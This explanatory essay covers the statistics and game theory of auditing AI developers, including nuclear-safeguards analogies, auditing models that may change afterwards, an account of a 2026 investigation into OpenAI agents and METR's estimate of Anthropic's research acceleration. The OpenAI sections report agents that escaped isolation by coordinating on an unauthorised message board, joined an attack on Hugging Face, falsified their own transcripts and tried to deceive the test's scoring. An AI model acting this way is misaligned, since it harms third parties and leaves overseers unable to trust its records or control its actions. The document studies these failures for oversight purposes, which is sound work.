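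These methods protect a transcript only after it enters the log. They do not show that it was accurate when it entered, or that every run has a transcript. If four of the 40 teams never log anything, every digest will match and the estimate will still leave out 100,000 runs. Gaps in the numbering reveal deleted entries but not runs that never received a number. The auditor has to look for those runs using evidence from outside the log, such as compute accounting or reports from staff.

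### Making violation unprofitable

An auditor who examines only a small part of a company may still discourage violations if the company expects to lose more from getting caught than it would gain from the violation. Researchers study this with inspection games, models in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party obeys the rules. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s. They treat it as an extension of statistical testing in which the data come not from nature but from a party that chooses its actions with the inspector's methods in mind.

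Suppose a violation gains the developer *g* if nobody detects it and costs *L* if someone does, while obeying the rule gains and costs nothing. With an overall chance of detection *P*, the developer's average gain from a violation is

(1 − *P*)*g* − *PL*.

This is negative, so violation does not pay, when

*P* > *g*/(*g* + *L*).

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 9, the chance of detection has to exceed 10%. That chance depends on how often the auditor inspects and how often an inspection detects an existing violation. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also treats these two probabilities separately. If inspections detect existing violations half the time, the auditor has to inspect more than 20% of the time to deter the developer. The auditor could therefore inspect nine of the example developer's 40 teams each month, chosen at random after the month's records are fixed.

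An auditor can deter a violation by reading far fewer transcripts than it would need to find one. Suppose a violation would take 100 agent runs, and the transcript of any one of them would reveal it. A random sample of 1,100 of the month's million transcripts has a 10.4% chance of including at least one of those runs, which is just enough to make the violation unprofitable. A 95% chance would take 29,500 transcripts. But an auditor that found nothing in the smaller sample would have learned little about whether the violation had happened.

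The inspector's incentives can undermine deterrence. If everyone obeys the rules, inspections cost money and find nothing, so the inspector is tempted to stop, and then people have a reason to break the rules again. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models this problem for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In the model, the inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying equals the cost of one check divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.20 per check, they would check 5% of passengers and 2% would not pay.

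An inspector can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an inspector using a "roulette wheel" or similar device so that others can verify the probability of an inspection. An AI auditor could write the rate into the contract and draw the teams by public lottery. Avenhaus shows that commitment can also solve a problem with false alarms, which harm even an honest party. If false alarms lower the example developer's average payoff from compliance from 0 to −0.2, the expected payoff from violation must be below −0.2 to deter it, and the required chance of detection rises from 10% to 12%. In his model, when false alarms can occur, full compliance is stable only if the inspector credibly announces a strategy and keeps to it.

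Munich checked passengers at roughly the recommended rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost, whereas in the model they would have covered all of it. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check. Those passengers' chance of being caught was lower than the share of passengers checked, as it would be for a developer that knew which teams the auditor would visit.

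### How far the deterrence result can be trusted

The 20% figure depends on payoffs that the auditor can only guess. If the developer gained 9 from the violation instead of 1, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50%. Inspections that succeed half the time could not reach that level even if the auditor inspected constantly. A developer in a close race might value a few weeks' lead very highly, and its estimate of *g* could change as soon as a rival released a new model.

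Detection also has to lead to a penalty. If only a third of detected violations were penalised, and the developer kept its gain in the other cases, the auditor would have to inspect more than 60% of the time. In a voluntary audit, the developer may be able to redact a finding or end the arrangement, in which case *L* may be little more than some embarrassment.

The simple game's weakest premise for an AI company seems to be that a single rational player decides whether to break the rules. A manager who skips a safety check may get the credit for finishing early while the company bears the penalty. If the manager personally loses nothing, no rate of inspection will deter them. An AI agent that breaks a rule because of how it was trained may not respond to the company's fines. Penalties can still reduce such violations if they lead the company to supervise its managers and agents better, but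 the simple game does not model how well that would work. *Inspection and crime prevention* drops the single rational player and takes an evolutionary perspective.

These objections make the formula a poor guide to the exact number of inspections. It is more useful for showing when inspection is unlikely to deter anyone because the gain is too large, the penalty too uncertain or the inspections too weak.

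### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long dealt with this problem. It tries to use the risk of early detection to deter states from misusing nuclear material, and acknowledges that it cannot provide absolute assurance. It calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects better detection to deter more. Its inspectors therefore base their plans on detection and do not try to calculate a state's *g* and *L*.

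To plan an inspection, nuclear inspectors need to know how much missing material would matter, how quickly they must detect its loss, what probability of detection they need, and how many false alarms they can accept. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numbers for all four in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements.

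The relevant amount is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. IAEA training slides give it as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time limit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. It is one month for material such as separated plutonium, three months for the same kind of material in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs much more processing. These limits also determine how often inspectors visit.

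Suppose a store holds 400 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, so four containers hold a significant quantity. If four are empty, inspectors have to check about 175 containers, chosen at random, for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four, by the same formula as for bad agent runs. For a 50% chance, 64 are enough.

Inspectors also sometimes travel at a moment's notice, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2022). Nuclear Engineering International describes portable measuring instruments that suit unannounced visits because they fit in a car. A short-notice visit has a similar purpose to a digest, since it leaves the operator little time to rearrange the store after learning what the inspectors will check.

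Random selection and surprise inspections do not help with a store that inspectors do not know about. For decades, the IAEA concentrated on material at sites that states had declared. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) notes that the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War highlighted the limits of this system. After the discovery of undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in some states, the agency began a programme in 1993 to improve its checks on whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to a model agreement in 1997 that gave the agency additional tools. Similarly, an AI auditor who draws perfect random samples from a company's log can miss activity that the log leaves out.

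The comparison with AI fails in other respects. Stocktaking can reveal that 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, but not that someone has copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the original intact. There is no agreed "significant quantity" for AI misbehaviour. Monthly visits may also be far too infrequent if an agent could copy the weights in hours. States accept inspections under formal agreements with the IAEA, while many AI audits depend on the developer's continued consent.

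An AI auditor has an advantage over a nuclear inspector in one respect. With very little computation, a company can produce a cryptographic digest of a log of a million transcripts, so that any later change to the log can be detected. There is no equivalent for a stock of plutonium.

### Testing a model that may change after the audit

Fixed records describe what has already happened, but an auditor who tests a model usually wants to know how it will treat users after the audit, when the company may have altered it. Most of the theory on this question concerns models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor estimates the demographic parity gap, the model's approval rate for one group minus its approval rate for another.

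*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) distinguishes accurate estimates from manipulation-proof ones. An accurate estimate is close to the fairness gap of the model the auditor tested. A manipulation-proof estimate is also close to the gap of any other model the company could switch to that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. The auditor can enforce that condition by repeating the queries later.

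As with random transcripts, the number of queries needed for an estimate accurate to within *ε* is proportional to 1/*ε*². A margin of five percentage points with 95% confidence requires at most about 1,540 queries, or 770 per group.

The stronger guarantee can require far more queries. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the model always rejects one group and can accept or reject any of the *n* possible applicants in the other. About 16 random queries are enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points. But if the auditor has queried fewer than half of the *n* applicants, the company might be able to reverse its decisions on all the others and move the gap by more than 50 points. With a million possible applicants, the manipulation-proof estimate therefore takes at least about 500,000 queries.

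The auditor can do better by knowing which models the company could use. If there are *H* of them, a number of queries proportional to

ln(*H*)/*ε*²

is enough for a manipulation-proof estimate. A list of a million possible models multiplies the basic 1/*ε*² by only about 14. But a neural network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has so many possible settings that ln(*H*) is about 11 billion, and the formula then promises nothing useful. Yan and Zhang also found a method that needs the fewest queries of any method without random choices, but proved that even approximating the number it needs is computationally intractable in general.

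Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, examined models flexible enough to fit any set of answers. If the auditor queries a share *s*₁ of one group and *s*₀ of the other, the gaps that remain possible span a range of

2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₀).

With no queries, the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Querying a tenth of each group reduces the range only to 1.8, and no choice of queries can beat a random sample that takes the same share of each group. In the paper's experiments, simple models on the larger datasets left much less room for change, while more flexible models were generally harder to audit. The paper concludes that regulators should get more than black-box access.

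An auditor who worries only about the gap growing in one direction can gain something by choosing the queries. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company could still increase it. Let *N* be the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, *B* the number of queries and *s* the size of the larger group. However the auditor chooses the queries, the possible increase is at least

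(*N* − *B*)/*s*,

or zero if *B* is larger than *N*. Suppose there are two groups of 5,000 applicants and the model approves half of each, so that *N* is 5,000. After 1,000 well-chosen queries, the gap could still grow from 0 to 80 points. With 1,000 random queries it could grow to about 90, because only half of them would fall on decisions that matter. Even 4,000 well-chosen queries, covering 40% of all applicants, would leave room for a 20-point gap. These are worst cases for a company with an unlimited choice of models. When Verma and colleagues tried it with real types of model, the increases were smaller than the formula allows.

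A company might also give the auditor different answers from those it gives users during the audit itself. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, split evenly between two groups, two false answers are enough to hide one percentage point of the gap between them. An auditor who already knows the true answers to five random cases, perhaps from using the public service, would catch the deception only about 2.5% of the time.

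An auditor can make false answers riskier by keeping some information private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest comparing the company's answers with cases whose correct answers the auditor has collected independently. They prove that the comparison offers no protection if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible, because the company can then choose answers that look plausible and fair.

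Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues hide the auditor's questions from the company instead. The company answers a long list of cases and sends the auditor a digest of its answers. The auditor looks up a random part of the list, with encryption that hides which entries it reads, and can verify that the answers have not changed since the digest was sent. One lookup in an eight-gigabyte database took under four seconds. Because the company does not know which answers will be checked, it has to falsify more of them to be fairly sure of passing, and in simulations this often about doubled the chance of exposure. That chance remained very low on a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases. The advantage also shrinks if the company is willing to accept a substantial risk of failing. The auditor can use the digest only to confirm that the company kept to its answers,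 and still needs known cases to check that users get the same answers.

All these results concern simple decisions and a single measure of fairness. An AI agent can respond in far more ways, so black-box queries alone probably give even weaker guarantees about its later behaviour. An auditor with deeper access can avoid much of the problem by taking a digest of the model's weights, instructions and filters, then using it to check that the company is still running the same system. The ordinary estimate from about 1,540 queries then remains valid for the same mix of cases until the system changes. A company that updated its model every week would need a new test each time, or about 80,000 queries a year.

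## The 2026 investigation of 1,200 agents at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Investigators who arrive after an incident have less choice about what to observe than auditors who plan ahead, because the activity is over and the company knows better than they do which records exist.

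Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident from OpenAI's offices and published a 91-page report on 26 August. Partway through, they estimated that their transcripts contained only a minority of the activity behind the attack. They then obtained most of the rest, so the case shows what an investigator can learn from a minority of the activity and from most of it.

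### What the investigators had and what they lacked

The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as 7 to 13 July, the week almost all the evidence came from.

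The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. Semafor compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels, which would take one person about 27 years to read at one a day. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

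The investigators could not query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers too. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for a run, but no times for individual actions. The investigators did not get the fuller set of transcripts until their last two days on site.

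| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | None yet |
| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% of board activity |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents but redacted the exact number. Cotra gave the same rough figure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the 1,200 agents on the board were a small fraction of the total, and that most of the others never found the board.

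Without the total number of agents launched, outsiders can only set an upper limit on how common the behaviour was in the test as a whole. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% of them joined the attack. About 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the board at some point joined. Among the 533 that were established in the group, having been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though some only briefly. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures how many of the other agents would have joined if they had found the board.

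### From 30% coverage to more than 90%

OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much they were missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of these concerned the attack, but the investigators' transcripts included the writers of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found the writers of six.

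Three out of 15 is 20%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%, which shows little more than that a large part was missing. OpenAI then repeated the test on 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those. Because the test missed some matches, OpenAI put the true share at roughly 30%. A random set of 285 of the 1,200 agents would have contained about 24% of the messages on average, so by this measure, searching for signs of the intrusion worked only slightly better than choosing agents at random.

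The estimate probably helped the investigators get more data. On 3 August they had proposed a broader set of records, but said they could go ahead with the existing ones if they described the gaps. OpenAI chose the second, quicker option. In their draft of 7 August, the investigators warned that the transcripts held only a minority of the activity and that they might have missed important events. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed the problem and invited them back to study a larger set.

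The larger set changed the investigators' account of what had happened. During the first two visits, they thought a name that kept appearing in messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third, they learned that it belonged to an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. A random quarter of the agents would include both sides of only about 6% of exchanges between two agents, which helps explain why the investigators could detect the group early but not reconstruct how it worked.

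### What "well over 95%" and "a bit over 90%" measure

OpenAI selected most of the final transcripts with a simple search for agents that ran either of the two models and had records mentioning the board. The investigators again drew 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding files. For each message, they had an AI agent search every transcript for the exact action that wrote it, and try other methods if that search failed.

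The AI agent found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent in the dataset that had probably written the message, directly or through an automated script, but not the action itself. Some of these messages came after the transcript ended, and others came from periods whose records had been lost when an agent's computer returned to an earlier state. One message had no identifiable writer. (The rows of METR's published table add up to 101, so one case may appear twice, but this makes little difference.)

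The two percentages therefore answer different questions:

- "Well over 95%" is the share of board activity by agents that have a transcript in the dataset. In the sample it was 99 out of 100.
- "A bit over 90%" is the share of board activity that those transcripts actually record. In the sample it was 93 out of 100.

With only 100 messages, the 95% range is about 94.6% to nearly 100% for the first figure and 86% to 97% for the second. The investigators separately estimated that lost periods removed about 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they reached the board, which supports the second figure.

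According to METR's report, OpenAI estimated that the copy of the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software system. Agents had left some of these messages elsewhere in the system. The investigators considered the estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. It does not cover information that agents shared outside the system, which scans of the transcripts suggested was a small minority of the total.

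The sample of 100 messages cannot test that last claim, because it came from the main board and OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for mentions of that board. A group of agents that communicated only somewhere else would be missing from both sources, and the investigators could still have traced 99 of the 100 messages. The test is much stronger evidence about other kinds of agent that used the board. If a third model had written a tenth of the messages, for example, the investigators would almost certainly have found more than one they could not trace.

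The test also relied on OpenAI for both the board and the transcripts. If someone had removed an agent's messages from the board and its transcript from the dataset, the traced share would have stayed the same. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. The agents may also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since some had by then gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to make this feasible. The investigators found failed attempts to change or delete messages but no successful ones, though they had no transcripts from the last days before the board was copied. Hugging Face's published timeline provides a partial check from outside OpenAI, and it gives the same date, 13 July, for the agents' loss of access.

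### Reconstructing the times of actions

To work out the order of the agents' actions, the investigators had to estimate when each one happened. Command output sometimes included the real time, and the investigators used these times as fixed points. They estimated the times of the steps in between by assuming that every step took equally long. If an agent's command output showed 10:00 at one step and 10:20 40 steps later, they would put the step halfway between at 10:10.

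The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, half the errors were under about 12 seconds and 99.8% were under five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the tests provide little evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without known times, or at the beginnings and ends of transcripts.

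OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions from a separate record, which provided a useful independent check. The ten fixed points were all correct to within a few seconds, and the ten estimates between fixed points were all correct to within a few minutes. However, ten correct estimates could easily occur even if a fifth of such estimates were badly wrong.

The reconstructed times are accurate enough for METR's hourly charts and for ordering events that were hours apart. They are less reliable for deciding which of two agents made a discovery first. One falsified entry seemed to predate the board, and the investigators concluded that this was probably an error.

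### Using AI to read the transcripts

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. OpenAI gave them free use of the model, worth about $400,000 at list prices, and eventually raised their rate limit tenfold. The investigators ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different behaviour, such as joining the attack, deceiving people or trying to alert a human. For every section of a transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up the results.

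These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read all of it closely. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". One AI agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators caught these errors, sometimes only after a while, and expect others remain.

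The investigators also noticed a bias that more data would not remove. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent wrote an innocent description of a harmful change to a Hugging Face project, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no clear lie by an AI reader, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

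For several findings, mistakes by the AI reader probably cause more error than missing records do. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. The transcripts cover most of the relevant activity, so the behaviour was probably rare. But nobody measured how many real cases the AI reader missed, so the true count could be considerably higher.

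### Counting falsified entries

Some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, replacing the real result of a command with a false one. An earlier search for deception had found none of these cases. The investigators came across examples during follow-up work on their third visit, then searched for more and found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

The count of 96 affected transcripts is a minimum, because the new search also missed cases that the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the board. If the AI reader flagged no unaffected transcripts and found 80% of the affected ones, the true total would be 120. If it found only half, the total would be 192, or 15% of the set. The investigators had no random sample of transcripts labelled by people, so they could not estimate what share the AI reader had found and correct the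 count.

Every falsified entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but a good falsification would be made to avoid detection. Their best argument against large-scale falsification is that if agents had progressed from crude tests to invisible changes, they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate quality. The absence of such attempts makes large-scale falsification unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

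The estimate of how many agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts depended as much on the definition as on the catch rate. Under a strict reading, at least 20% of agents expressed a clear interest. About 50% met looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of deceiving the test's scoring program.

### Which conclusions have nearly complete evidence

The existence and scale of the collaboration are the best-supported findings, because the investigators had the main board and could trace almost every sampled message to an agent. Even if they had missed a tenth of the activity, there would still be about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. The count of 700 attackers is less exact because it depends on an AI reader's judgement of what counts as taking part, but a moderate error would not change the conclusion that hundreds took part. The sequence of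 major events is also well supported, to within a few hours.

The agents' motives are much less certain. The investigators used AI models to label the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The models labelled 97 as interested in how the test was scored, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. An agent could have several labels, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. The 100 agents were not a random sample of the 700, so those that joined earlier or later may have had different reasons.

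METR's report also quotes many agents that accepted risks to their own tasks for the benefit of others. These quotations show that some agents reasoned in this way, but not how common it was, because AI readers selected them as interesting. It is also unclear how many agents refused to take part in the attack. METR describes one that refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes two that seem to be different agents from METR's, but neither report gives a count.

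The investigation mostly did not cover causes. OpenAI blames several factors, including training that had rewarded cheating, tasks with no known solution, and training in teamwork that carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. It found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved, though these made up only 22% of the 898 tasks in the test. The association is strong, but agents given these tasks may also have run for longer and had more time to find the board. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment, such as giving the same model solvable tasks with the same time limit.

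The gap in the period covered is even larger. OpenAI traces the first message of this kind to 12 May and the last stage of the intrusion to 19 July, a period of 69 days, but the investigators had good coverage of only seven. They saw a single transcript from before 6 July, in which agents were already coordinating, so they could not study how the coordination began. They also had no transcripts of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Coverage of a bit over 90% for one week could easily be under 10% for the whole episode, depending on how much happened in the other nine weeks.

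The choice of incident, as well as the dates, limited what the investigators could find. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes traces of unauthorised activity that a group of independent researchers later found on the open web. The researchers believe that the activity came from a separate set of OpenAI agents, and some of it dates from May. The investigators could not have found these agents by reading their 1,300 transcripts more carefully, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts for a different incident.

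### The critics and the replies

The main objections appeared in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the post that announced the results on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter objected to the short time frame and the fixed list of questions, which excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Another argued that the investigators should have withdrawn if OpenAI would not show them how the coordination had started.

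A third commenter replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first access proved insufficient. The later visits raised coverage from roughly 30% to over 90%, so this is a good answer to the complaint about missing transcripts, but it doesn't address the complaint about scope because the extra data came from the same period and concerned the same questions. If the investigators had withdrawn, they would have drawn attention to the limits but left the public with only OpenAI's account of that week.

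Critics also pointed out that the investigators could not run experiments on the main model, such as changing its instructions to see whether it still looked for ways to cheat. One of the investigators replied that root causes were out of scope. That is a fair defence, but it means the report cannot establish what caused the behaviour. OpenAI later ran such an experiment and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce attempts to compromise its infrastructure more than 100-fold. The outside investigators did not verify this result.

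Some of the strongest criticism concerned the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. If such models protected one another, the method would fail when it was most needed. Greenblatt replied, in a post reproduced by The Code, that the investigators had no strong reason to expect sabotage and still gained a fairly good overall picture of the agents' reasoning. That seems reasonable for this incident, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. The argument would be weak for a model that had learned to hide its aims, and the bias that the investigators observed can occur without deliberate sabotage. The investigators could have checked for this bias by giving a random sample of the transcripts to people or to another company's model.

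Another commenter argued that the report was not independent at all, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information and decide whether to invite the same people again. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from allowing future investigations had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report noted it.

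The private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, which paraphrases others. Readers can still follow the coverage estimate from the published counts, but they have to trust the investigators' account of what the agents meant.

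## The 2026 estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

An auditor who wants to know how much AI speeds up a company's research has no record of what the researchers would have done without it, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had over a million records, left by the agents, of the events they wanted to reconstruct. In 2026, METR published three assessments bearing on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, one in May and two on 5 November. It had much deeper access for the later two.

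### The May review

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

Anthropic had given METR some non-public material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report also relied on internal tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

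METR thought the survey provided little information about the level of risk. It had too few respondents and answer options, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 15 randomly chosen employees all say that a model cannot do their job, as many as 18% of the whole staff might disagree, by the same calculation as for a clean sample of transcripts. Asking more people would reduce that error, but it wouldn't help if most of them misjudge how much AI contributes to their work.

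METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

That evidence concerned whether the model could take over research. METR pointed out that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could automate it, and that the report's argument overlooked this. For example, a model that cannot do a researcher's job might still let the researcher finish in half the time.

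### The two versions of the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 includes an updated threshold for automated AI R&D. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in the company's safety policy, which took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to computing power or other inputs. Checking this requires estimating both the rate of progress over time and how much of the increase AI automation caused.

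*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private wording. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

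METR's suggestion seems right, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any plausible error in the estimate. METR's estimate in November had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty around 1.97 were proportionally as wide, and equal in both directions, the true figure would have about a 46% chance of being above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but it would still be higher than a reader would infer from "not yet".

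It is hard to say how much the private wording contributed to METR's finding that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. METR wrote the review containing that finding during its longer assessment at the company and could use the same data for both.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the longer assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They began two months before Anthropic announced its offer of employee-like access, and the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

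The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's fuller list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The list includes measurements from the main stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

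The interviews partly met an earlier request from outside the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded to a claim that Claude Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. It proposed that a third party survey or interview employees, managers and leaders, and that the results be public.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied on scores supplied by Anthropic for the newest models. METR and Anthropic had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

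### Turning benchmark scores into a trend

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created the original using item response theory, a method for comparing people who have sat different exams. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

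1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of *θ*, *d* and *a* that best fit all the results together, so two models can have comparable abilities even if they took partly different tests.

A benchmark that is too easy provides little information about ability. If *a* is 1, raising *θ* from 4 to 5 points above the difficulty increases the expected score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way, which makes the newest models' ability the hardest to estimate.

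The speed-up is a ratio of two slopes:

(points gained per year since October 2025)/(points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025).

METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

Data on unreleased models helped because a slope is hard to estimate over a short period, and the newest internal models lengthen the period as well as adding data points. Suppose scores typically fall about 2 points above or below the trend line. Four models spread evenly over six months would let us estimate the slope only to within about 10.5 points a year. Eight models would narrow that to 8.5 over the same six months, or to 4.2 over a full year. If the old slope was 15 points a year and the new one is 30, going from four models over six months to eight over a year narrows the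 range for the speed-up from 1.3–2.7 times to 1.7–2.3 times.

In the spring, an outsider working from public scores could get very different estimates of the speed-up, depending on where the faster trend was taken to begin. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the progress up to Claude Mythos Preview, shows the difference. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

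Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's scores had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models don't fit that explanation. Including the most recent of these scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

They left other explanations open. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's published graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump may not happen again, while a steeper slope might continue.

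A trend can also steepen because the mix of things it measures changes. Todd gives a revenue example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total grew, even without either company's growth speeding up. A line through Anthropic's best models might similarly steepen when the company adds a larger family of models, as it did with Mythos.

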